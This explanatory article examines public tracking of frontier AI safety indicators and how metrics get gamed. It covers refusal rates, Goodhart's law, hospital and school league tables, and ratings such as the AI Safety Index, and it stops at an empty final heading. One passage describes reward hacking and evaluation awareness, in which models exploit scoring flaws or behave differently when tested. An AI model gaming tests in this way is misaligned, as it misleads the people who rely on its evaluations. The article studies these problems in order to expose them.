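# Public tracking of frontier AI safety indicators and the gaming of metrics

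## What safety indicators are, and why measuring them can backfire

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train AI models at or near the most advanced level available. Governments, customers and the public want to know how safe those models are and whether the companies handle the risks carefully. Nobody can observe safety directly, so people count and rate things that seem to bear on it, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request or whether a company has a plan for dangerous capabilities. They publish the results so that others can compare companies, models and years. Supporters of public tracking hope that it will push developers to behave better. The standing worry is that developers will learn to improve the numbers without changing their behaviour.

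### From a refusal rate to a tracker

An indicator is a defined quantity or rating that serves as evidence about something nobody can observe directly. A simple example is a model's refusal rate. A tester writes 1,000 requests that a responsible chatbot should refuse (such as how to make a nerve agent or empty a stranger's bank account), gives them to the model and counts the refusals. If the model refuses 940, its refusal rate is 94 per cent.

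The refusal rate is a definite number, but it is much less clear what it is evidence of. It depends on which 1,000 requests the testers chose and whether they count a lecture followed by half the instructions as a refusal. People who mean harm may phrase their requests in ways that no tester thought of. The indicator also has a serious flaw, because a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, scores 100 per cent.

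An indicator's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what people say it measures, and many AI measurements besides refusal rates have problems with it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the concepts AI testers care about are often abstract and contested. Their example is misinformation. A tester can judge from a model's output whether a statement is true, and an accuracy percentage measures only that. Finding out whether people would believe the statement requires studies with human subjects, and how it would spread depends on the platforms around the model.

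A target is a level of an indicator that someone has promised or is obliged to reach by a stated time, such as a refusal rate of 99 per cent by December. A tracker is a public, regularly updated record of indicators that allows comparison between developers, between models or over time. A dashboard is a tracker in visual form.

The obvious repair for the refusal rate is to add a second indicator, the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Sooner or later someone will want to boil the two down to one number. A number or grade computed from several indicators is a composite score, and the usual recipe is a weighted average:

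score = w × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (harmless requests answered)

where w is the weight on refusals, between 0 and 1. Three invented models show what happens.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| B | 80% | 85% | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 90 |

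With equal weights, A and B tie, although A turns away three in ten legitimate users and B complies with one harmful request in five. With a heavy weight on refusals, the useless model comfortably beats B. The last two columns differ only in an opinion about how much each failure matters. In *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, an essay of summer 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco object to single scores because they hide trade-offs between different aspects of performance and make readers overconfident. They add that demand for such scores persists because regulators want thresholds and the public wants clear judgments.

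### Models, companies and pace

Some indicators describe a model's behavior, as the refusal rate does. Others cover what a company does, such as whether it let outsiders test the model before release and whether it has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A third kind measures how fast development is moving, for example by the length of the tasks that the newest models can finish unaided or the computing power used to train them.

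A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might release a model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests but have no plan for what to do if its next model can help design a pathogen. Another company might have exemplary policies and a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass. Measurements of pace reveal little about the safety of any particular model, but they help estimate how much time is left to prepare. If a dangerous capability is a year away, a safeguard that takes two years to build won't be ready in time.

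The indicators also differ in the evidence they need. Testing a model requires access to it and repeated runs because, as Weidinger and colleagues note, the same input can produce different outputs. Rating a company mostly requires reading documents and exercising judgment, and a company can write a new policy much faster than it can change its habits. Developers have a clear incentive to look safe, but their incentives on pace are mixed because they may want to look fast to investors and unhurried to regulators.

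### Inputs, processes and outcomes

Indicators also differ in how closely they relate to harm. An input indicator measures resources, such as the number of safety staff. A process indicator measures activity, such as whether the company ran its tests before release or how quickly it reported an incident. An outcome indicator measures what happened in the world, such as how many people lost money to fraud that a model helped commit.

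Running a refusal test is a process. The resulting refusal rate is best read as a forecast of outcomes, which may prove wrong. It looks like an outcome itself, but nobody is hurt or protected during the test.

People ultimately care about outcomes, and some fields have plenty of data on them. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2015 report in which the American road safety agency estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. They also describe how a database of side-effect reports helped doctors discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dose for males aged 12 to 17. These data exist because crashes and side effects are common enough to count and because somebody collects the reports.

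There is no such series for the harms that worry AI safety researchers most, such as a mass-casualty biological attack planned with a model's help or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Waiting for one would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen. A clean record is not very reassuring either. Suppose that ten developers operate for three years without a catastrophe, which makes thirty company-years. If each company-year carried an independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p) to the power of 30, which falls below 5 per cent only once p exceeds about 9.5 per cent. At the usual statistical standard, the clean record is therefore compatible with a risk of 9 per cent per company per year, which would be appalling. This calculation is generous, because it assumes that the risk stays constant even though the models keep changing.

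A second, less excusable cause of this scarcity is that the field is poor at recording the lesser harms that do happen. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report on monitoring AI systems after release. As Gasser and colleagues summarise it, tests before release have grown sophisticated, but monitoring afterwards is so underdeveloped that experts lack a common vocabulary for it. The tests also seldom come close to real use. According to figures cited by Weidinger and colleagues, fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations by December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system.

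Trackers therefore rely on inputs, processes and test results, which are also the things a developer can most easily change without making anyone safer.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the danger began as a joke about British monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and his memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) recounts what followed. The Bank asked him to find out whether the amount of money that people and firms held moved in a stable way with incomes and interest rates. His results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested that it did. The Bank then used them as one argument for lifting its controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could keep money growth in check if that relationship was stable.

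The relationship broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart noticed that similar breakdowns had happened in most developed countries, and that the worst almost always affected the measure of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He wrote this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its research lists the paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law.

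*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a version of the law in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's memoir omits "tend to", which makes the claim much stronger than the limited evidence for it can support.

Goodhart attributes much of the surge in money to the new regime, though some critics blamed lax policy. The regime encouraged banks to compete for large deposits, at interest rates so attractive that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The banks wanted market share and had no interest in how the money statistics looked. The relationship failed without anyone cheating, because a policy that relied on it changed what banks did.

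Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, made a similar claim that is closer to the worry about AI. He may have made it first, since versions of it date from 1969. Under Campbell's law, the more heavily a society relies on a social statistic for its decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the statistic, and the more the statistic will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some police did not record complaints until they had solved them, so the statistic lost its value. Burglars caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to a series of old burglaries, possibly including some they had not committed, which damaged justice itself. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted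 that most of it was anecdotal.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the spread of audit through British universities, and adapts a line from a chapter that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Gasser and colleagues use the sentence as their definition of a "measurement trap" but attribute the observation to Goodhart in 1975.

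Goodhart's law, in its present-day sense, is the tendency of a measure to become less informative about its goal once people stand to gain or lose by it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms that can cause this.

### Goal substitution and manipulation

Pressure on an indicator can cause harm even when every reported figure is accurate. In goal substitution, effort moves from the real goal to the measured part of it. Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, though the placement figures were accurate. An AI developer would do the same if it trained its model to refuse anything that mentions poisons or passwords. The refusal rate would in fact rise to 99 per cent, but the model would also refuse to help toxicology students and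 people locked out of their own accounts.

Manipulation means improving the reported value by changing the data, the test conditions, the definition or the selection of results. Gasser and colleagues retell the standard case, in which Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and altered the car's performance during them. A developer could do something similar by running the refusal test with an extra filter that paying customers never get or, less noticeably, by dropping the forty requests on which its model does worst. "Gaming" covers both manipulation and deliberate goal substitution.

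The two problems need different remedies. An auditor who checks the figures may well catch the forty missing requests, but will find nothing wrong with the over-cautious model, whose figures are correct. Only a better indicator, or a second one alongside it, can fix that problem. A held-out test, whose questions the tester keeps secret from developers, prevents them from training a model on those exact questions, but it doesn't ensure that the questions measure the right thing.

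AI models can also game metrics themselves. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Volkswagen needed engineers to write its deceptive software, but Gasser and colleagues stress that models can adapt to test conditions without any human telling them to. Their conclusion that every metric must decay under enough pressure, and that test results feed straight into what a model learns, seems too strong as a general description. A test result shapes a model only if the developer trains on it or uses it to choose between versions, and developers can refrain from both.

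### Why the question is pressing in 2026

A frontier developer has access to its model before anyone else, runs the tests and decides which results to publish, so on release day its own figures are usually the most complete. Checking them independently is expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that when Stanford researchers ran their HELM test suite on 30 models in 2022, a single pass required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on high-end AI chips for the open ones, even though two developers provided free access.

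The audience for these figures has grown. Weidinger and colleagues found that scores from fixed test sets, which were suited to research, were being used in marketing material, procurement guidelines and public policy debates. By the summer of 2026, Gasser and colleagues were describing entire development pipelines organised around standardised tests and safety audits, with increasingly public results that companies use to compete with one another. When a purchasing department writes a 99 per cent refusal rate into a contract, or a legislature writes one into a statute, the indicator becomes a target. Unless the purchaser or legislature also pays for someone else to run the test, the company will measure its own compliance.

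## How publishing indicators puts pressure on organisations

Publishing an indicator changes what an organisation does only if somebody reacts to it or the organisation's managers expect somebody to. Researchers have studied this in hospitals, schools and governments for much longer than in AI companies. Publicity seems to have improved what organisations did in Wisconsin and Wales, while the United Nations' global goals have mostly changed how governments talk.

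### From a published figure to changed conduct

Suppose a tracker shows that a company's chatbot complies with one harmful request in five. For this to put pressure on the company, readers have to understand the figure, and for that they need a comparison. One in five might be the best rate in the industry, even though it sounds bad. If the tracker also shows that three rival chatbots each comply with one in fifty, readers can tell that the company is doing worse than those rivals. They also have to know whom to blame. If a bank runs the chatbot through a cloud provider and adds its own filter, the bank, the provider and the developer can each blame the other two.

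Readers then need some way to make the company better or worse off, such as cancelling a contract, turning down a job or withdrawing a licence. Without one, an alarming figure produces only indignation, which companies can tolerate for quite a while. Managers respond to the reaction they expect. They may act before a large customer has seen the figure if they expect to lose that customer over it, but they will probably ignore the figure if they think nobody reads the tracker.

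Finally, the managers must be able to act on the problem in time. A figure published after the company has replaced the chatbot can still embarrass the company, but it comes too late to affect whether anyone buys that chatbot.

If any one of these steps fails, publishing the indicators has no effect. If there were five steps and each independently worked 80% of the time, all five would work only about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

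### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care around Madison, Wisconsin, published a comparison of 24 local hospitals called *QualityCounts*. It covered deaths and complications, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and gave each hospital a plus, a circle or a minus in categories such as cardiac care and maternity care. It listed the best hospitals at the top of the page, highlighted with a band of colour. The Alliance distributed the report in the Madison newspaper, mailed it to employees' homes and left copies in libraries.

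Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used the public release to test whether publishing performance data has an effect beyond informing hospitals. They randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or nothing. Seven hospitals dropped out for lack of usable data. About nine months after the release, the researchers surveyed the remaining 115 about their efforts to improve. Two years after the release, they examined patients' results, which they published in *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005).

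| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in maternity care (out of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care (out of 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with low maternity scores that were working to reduce haemorrhage after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with low maternity scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | nearly two-thirds of 12 |

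The haemorrhage figures are the most striking, because the hospitals thought haemorrhage was a major cause of their low maternity scores. Hospitals that received a private report knew as much about their own maternity results as hospitals whose results were in the newspaper, but most did nothing about them. In areas the public report didn't cover, the three groups behaved alike and concentrated on matters such as pain control and preventing falls. Publicity also annoyed hospitals. Staff at the publicly reported hospitals had the lowest opinion of the data, especially where maternity scores were worst, but as a group these hospitals still did the most to improve.

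Some low-scoring hospitals would have recovered anyway, because a bad score in one year is partly bad luck. But the comparison groups should have benefited from chance just as much, so it doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. A more serious problem is that nobody assigned the 24 public-report hospitals at random. The Alliance was their customer and had been pressing them on quality before the study. The researchers ran no survey before the release, to avoid alerting the hospitals, so they can't rule out that the 24 were already more active.

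The case for publicity over private feedback is also weaker than the table suggests. When Hibbard and colleagues analysed changes in the underlying maternity scores, allowing for hospital size, hospitals with either kind of report did better than those with none, and there was practically no difference between public and private reports. A difference reappeared only when they excluded one large regional hospital whose rating had fallen, which is not very persuasive because they made the exclusion after seeing the results. The randomised comparison, between private reports and no report, favoured private reports in this analysis.

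A later review in The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, gives the finding some support. It covers nearly a dozen studies that examined whether public reporting stimulates improvement activities, and they fairly consistently found that it does. However, hospitals can start such activities more easily than they can make patients healthier, and Hibbard and colleagues described earlier evidence on death rates as mixed. Public reporting may also have worked better in Madison than it would elsewhere. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven communities where employers had created hospital report cards. The effects varied greatly, and some report cards achieved little because employers and hospitals disagreed over how to measure quality and whether to publish the results.

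### The end of school league tables in Wales

Wales provides a test of what happens when publication stops. From 1992 the government published annual tables of exam results for secondary schools in both England and Wales. Newspapers used them to rank schools by a single figure, the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs (exams taken at 16) at grade C or better. In July 2001 the recently created Welsh government abolished its tables, while England kept them. The curriculum, exams and inspections continued much as before.

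Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, used England to estimate what would have happened in Wales with the tables still in place. They matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones and compared the pupils who took their exams in 2000 and 2001 with those who took them from 2004 to 2008. The share with five good GCSEs rose from 49.8 to 54.6 per cent in Wales and from 46.4 to 54.7 per cent in England, so the estimated effect of abolition is the difference between the two changes:

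(54.6 − 49.8) − (54.7 − 46.4) = −3.5 percentage points

This figure barely changes after allowing for spending, pupils' earlier test scores and other differences. Over all their exams, Welsh pupils lost about 1.9 grades each relative to England, which the University of Bristol translates as a D instead of a B in one subject. Welsh results still improved, but more slowly than England's. The loss was 7.3 percentage points in the quarter of schools with the lowest earlier test scores and close to zero in the top quarter.

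Wales stopped publishing an official comparison that newspapers could print as a ranking, but each school's results remained on a government website, and local authorities continued to discuss them with schools. Of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff, 12 published their own main figure, and the five that did not had significantly worse results.

The results are reasonable evidence that schools did not narrowly game the ranking. If schools had concentrated on the ranked figure at the expense of everything else, abolishing the rankings should have hurt that figure far more than average exam points, which the rankings ignored, but the two fell behind by similar amounts. This doesn't rule out heavier coaching for exams in general, and Burgess and colleagues had no data on anything else that schools are for.

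The policy does not easily explain the timing of the gap, which was absent in 2004, peaked at 3.9 grades per pupil in 2006 and had shrunk to 2.0 by 2008, although the policy stayed the same. England introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005 and Wales in 2007, which may explain part of the rise and fall. These qualifications counted towards the results, but they replaced older equivalents and supplied just 4.3 per cent of the median English pupil's points in 2006. A check against primary schools, which had no comparable reform, also gives little reassurance. It produced a far larger effect, partly because Welsh primary scores had improved a lot, and the researchers doubted that teachers in the two countries had assessed pupils in the same way.

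A rival explanation is that Welsh pupils lost practice at taking tests. *Educational Policy in Wales since Devolution* (Davies, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) lists the 2004 abolition of the national tests known as SATs alongside the end of the tables. But in Burgess and colleagues' data, only the pupils who took GCSEs in 2008 had missed the tests at 14, and by then the gap was shrinking. Lost practice therefore can't explain much of the gap between 2005 and 2007, unless schools had stopped taking the tests seriously before they ended. The journal version (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2013) repeated the main findings of a marked loss relative to England and no loss among the top quarter of schools.

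### Who applies the pressure

There is little sign in either place that the pressure came from customers leaving. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays by people in the Alliance's health plans, in the year before the report and the year after, and found no shift towards better hospitals. In the first months, only 4 per cent of people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital. One reason is that over 85 per cent of the area's doctors belonged to groups that each worked with a single hospital, so a patient who wanted a new hospital usually needed a new doctor too. In Wales, the effect of abolition did not depend systematically on how many other schools were nearby, which is hard to reconcile with parental choice being the main cause.

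Concern for reputation is a better explanation. Managers of low-scoring Wisconsin hospitals correctly expected the report to hurt their public image but not their market share. Before the report, 40 per cent of the people surveyed could name a poorly rated hospital. Shortly afterwards, 63 per cent of those who had come across the report could do so, though this fell to 46 per cent after two years. People remembered bad ratings better than good ones. Reputation can also affect income, since the hospitals each raised an average of $250,000 a year from donors and other fund-raising.

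The argument that reputation mattered in Wales rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Parents had little choice of school and officials still had the data, which leaves public embarrassment. The University of Bristol policy brief *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* draws the same lesson from Welsh schools and from English hospitals under waiting-time targets. It is hardly independent confirmation, because it summarises an article by a co-author of the Welsh study.

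Comparison with peers can put pressure on organisations even when outsiders don't see the results, because professionals may dislike learning that others do the job better. Wisconsin's private reports are the closest to a test of this, although they contained less about other hospitals than the public-report group received. Their effect on maternity scores suggests that feedback alone has some influence, but their weak effect on haemorrhage work suggests that it is easy to ignore.

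Pressure from staff is mostly conjecture. Hibbard and colleagues point out that a hospital with a declining reputation may struggle to recruit and keep doctors and nurses, but they did not measure this. The argument should be stronger for companies that compete for a small number of specialists, as frontier developers do. Someone would still have to show that those specialists read the tracker and care about it.

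Legislators and regulators can act on a figure that the public never notices, and unlike customers and journalists, they can compel organisations to change. Wales came under political scrutiny when the international PISA tests allowed a comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom. As the University of Bristol recounts, the Welsh education minister, Leighton Andrews, said that the results reflected "systemic failure" and set out a rethink of policy in February 2011. Political attention did not guarantee better schools. In 2024 the Institute for Fiscal Studies found Welsh scores still below those of the other UK nations after a larger decline than in most countries. According to the news article *Call for major overhaul as Welsh education faces declining results*, the institute proposed report cards for individual schools that would inform parents without reviving the competition of league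 tables. The Welsh and Wisconsin evidence gives some reason to fear that removing this competition would remove what makes publication effective.

### Global goals with no one to answer for them

In 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, on matters from hunger to climate change, with 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. A team of 61 scholars later assessed more than 3,000 studies of the goals published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for changes in public debate, laws and policies, and institutions, such as new departments or programmes.

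They found that governments cite the Sustainable Development Goals in policy documents, and that 176 countries had presented reviews of their own progress at a UN forum. But very few governments had moved substantial money towards the goals, and many implemented the ones that suited their existing plans. Paraguay's development plan for 2030 dates from 2014, the year before the goals were adopted, and the government never merged the two. Four years after the goals were adopted, South Africa approved an energy plan under which coal would still supply 59 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030. However, some countries set up coordinating bodies, some cities went further than their national governments, and campaigners in several countries used the goals to hold officials to their promises.

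This evidence is weaker than that from Wisconsin or Wales. Every UN member state adopted the goals, so there is no comparison group, and the scholars had to rely on each study's assessment of cause and effect. The studies also covered less than half of the period to 2030. They support the claim that visible reform was rare more strongly than the claim that the goals made no difference.

Several things weaken the pressure that indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals put on governments. There are 232 official indicators, far too many for a newspaper reader to see who is doing badly. In *Defining a Sustainable Development Target Space for 2030 and 2050*, Van Vuuren, Zimm and colleagues accept that the indicators allow countries to track progress but find them too broad and complex for modelling how to reach the goals. They propose 36 targets instead, and note that even "hunger" needs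 a definition in kilocalories per day. Blame is also hard to assign, because no single government controls the climate and few of the politicians who signed up in 2015 could expect to be in office in 2030. The goals are not legally binding, and governments review themselves voluntarily, so a review can become self-promotion unless campaigners or other governments object.

Published indicators can influence governments. Poor PISA results alarmed Welsh ministers, and the World Bank's Doing Business ranking prompted governments to rewrite business rules. But progress also depends on the size of the task. A maternity ward can change how it treats haemorrhage within months, whereas ending hunger requires changes to farming, trade and incomes. Development goals such as ending hunger would therefore probably have fallen short even with excellent indicators.

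### Conditions for accountability

Hibbard and colleagues thought that three features of the Wisconsin report were probably necessary for its effect: wide distribution, a format that made the best and worst hospitals obvious, and the prospect of another report within a year or two. By 2005 the Alliance had still not published that second report. The hospitals may have been responding to the prospect of a report that never came, and a publisher can't expect that to work repeatedly.

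The conditions below combine these features with lessons from Wales and the global goals. An outsider can check whether an AI tracker meets each one. No one has tested the effect of each condition separately, so failing one is a reason to expect less of a tracker, but not to dismiss it.

1. Each figure belongs to a named organisation that has the power to change it. A count of AI incidents across the whole industry fails this condition, whereas a refusal rate for one company's model meets it.
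2. A reader without special training can see within a minute which organisations do worst, on a measure that is the same for all of them.
3. The figures reach people who have something to give or withhold. It should be possible to name a buyer, an employee or a regulator who has used the tracker, and the decision they used it for.
4. Managers expect those people to act. Evidence of this could come from interviews, board papers or a change that a company made shortly before a new edition.
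5. Another edition will appear on a known date, soon enough for the same managers to still be in charge, and it will show whether each organisation has improved.
6. The figures arrive before the decisions they should inform. For an AI model these include its release and its purchase, and a developer may replace a model within months.
7. Organisations can't leave the tracker or withhold their bad results. The silence of Cardiff's weaker schools is a fair guide to what voluntary disclosure produces.
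8. Improving the real thing is the easiest way to improve the figure. When Hibbard and colleagues asked the publicly reported hospitals how their scores would rise, 62 per cent mentioned efforts to improve care, but 15 per cent expected to manage it purely by changing how they coded their cases.

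## Trackers of AI companies' safety practices, and whether companies have responded

Several organisations now rate how carefully AI companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes one of the broadest ratings, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. In the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the best company got a C+. AI companies have rewritten many of their safety policies in recent years, adding some promises and loosening others, but it is much harder to establish whether the ratings influenced these changes.

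### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The institute picked nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. It assesses them on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain, "existential safety", covers extreme risks from future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Domain | Number of indicators | One of the indicators | Best grade |
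|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders can test a model before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on public safety tests | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether risk limits are concrete and measurable | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible plan for controlling such systems | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B |
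| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ |

The institute's staff gather evidence from company documents, news reports and published test results. They also send each company a 35-question survey about practices that companies seldom disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers and whether they pay their outside testers. For the Summer 2026 edition, the staff sent the survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. They sort the evidence and survey answers into a grading sheet for each domain, but other people do the grading.

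Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, grade the companies. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains he or she knows about. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. No formula converts the indicators into a grade, so a reviewer who thinks a company's whistleblowing record matters more than its legal structure can give the record more weight.

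The institute then converts the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, and averages the six domains:

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, although one has ten indicators and three have only four.

### The results, and how far to trust a change of grade

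| Company (and its models) | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta (Muse) | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen) | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI (Grok) | 0.65 | F | D | No |
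| DeepSeek (V3) | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral (Mistral Large) | 0.33 | F | Not rated | No |

One company improved on its Winter 2025 grade, four did worse and three stayed the same. Some of these changes may mean very little. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table but a C+ in the accompanying text. The table is probably right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and the other grades imply that a C+ starts at 2.3. If five reviewers had graded one of the domains and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C, its overall score would have been 0.7 / (5 × 6), or about 0.023, higher, and it would have kept its C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

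The assessment method also changed slightly. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain, and one reviewer joined the panel. The incidents clearly affected some grades. For example, xAI failed that domain after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

The reviewers' specific findings are more useful than the letter grades because a journalist or regulator can ask a company what it will do about each one. No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do harm, on the flagship model that the index assessed. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

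### What the index gives credit for

One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Volunteering answers to awkward questions is a form of openness, but a company that answers can benefit twice, because its answers also serve as evidence for other indicators. The five companies that answered hold the top five places, but the survey didn't necessarily put them there, because companies that take safety seriously are probably also more willing to discuss it. The direct effect should also be small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, the survey would be worth a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. That is more than enough to account for Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is far larger.

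Another indicator, which is harder to defend, gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A handful of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, but Z.ai's Peng Zhang was the only chief executive among the nine companies who signed. The indicator measures agreement with a policy rather than safety practices. An executive might think the ban unworkable and still test models carefully, and another might sign the letter without publishing a safety framework, as Zhang did. The signature can't have helped Z.ai much, since the company got a D for information sharing and an F for existential safety. But including an indicator like this gives companies an easy excuse to dismiss the other 36.

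Mistral, a French company that came last in its first appearance, told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection has some force for the indicator on fine-tuning, which covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. An open developer can't easily prevent this, though that may be a real danger of open models rather than a fault in the indicator. But an open developer can publish a whistleblowing policy or test for dangerous capabilities as well as a closed one can. The three Chinese companies also make open models, and all scored higher than Mistral. Mistral promised a safety framework at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and has not published it.

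The institute acknowledges a larger weakness, which is that it depends on what companies choose to disclose and has to assume that their official statements are true. A bad grade may therefore mean that a company is careless or just secretive. Companies reveal so little about how they protect their models from theft that the index does not try to grade it. The institute also concedes that safety tests probably understate harms such as chatbot users hurting themselves, that a company's safety culture is hard to observe, and that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. It does not mention, among these limitations, the credit that companies get for answering its own survey.

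### Scores for promises, proof and disclosure

OpenAI got a C in the index, 33 per cent in another assessment and 83 per cent in a third. The assessments were made at different times, but the scores probably differ mainly because each assessment counts different things.

The 33 per cent comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed only the text of twelve developers' safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100 per cent, and a firm promise ("we will" pause) scored higher than a vague one ("we may consider" a pause). Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, the median was 18 per cent and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice.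 But a framework that combined the best provision any developer had written on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most developers could score far higher by copying one another.

Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of their 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees can see exactly where. The confidential grades of the AI Safety Index don't allow this. But Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, and they point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the test results its framework had committed it to share. They also did this work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework. They disclose this, but it would be better if an organisation did not grade a document it had helped to write.

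In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments negotiated by the White House in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awarded a point wherever a company had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Some indicators are easy to meet, such as whether the company "advances AI safety research". The average for protecting models from theft was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero, which means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements and may have good reasons not to, and several of them hardly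 develop models at all.

A third approach is to score only disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers what companies reveal about how they build their models and what the models can do. In the 2025 edition, the mean score fell by 17 points to 41 out of 100 (Stanford University (2025) gives 40 in its news report). This does not establish that companies became more secretive, because the 2025 edition also revised the indicators, made several of them stricter and added four new companies. Any of these changes could have lowered the mean even if no company disclosed less than the year before. Finding out whether disclosure fell would require scoring the same companies on the old indicators. IBM scored highest, at 95, which is impressive as disclosure, but a company can disclose everything while doing very little for safety.

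The trackers count different things, so they rank companies differently, and a company that wants to look good can usually find one that rates it well. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained firmer promises. AI Lab Watch, which also counted factors such as published safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

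### Trackers that stop

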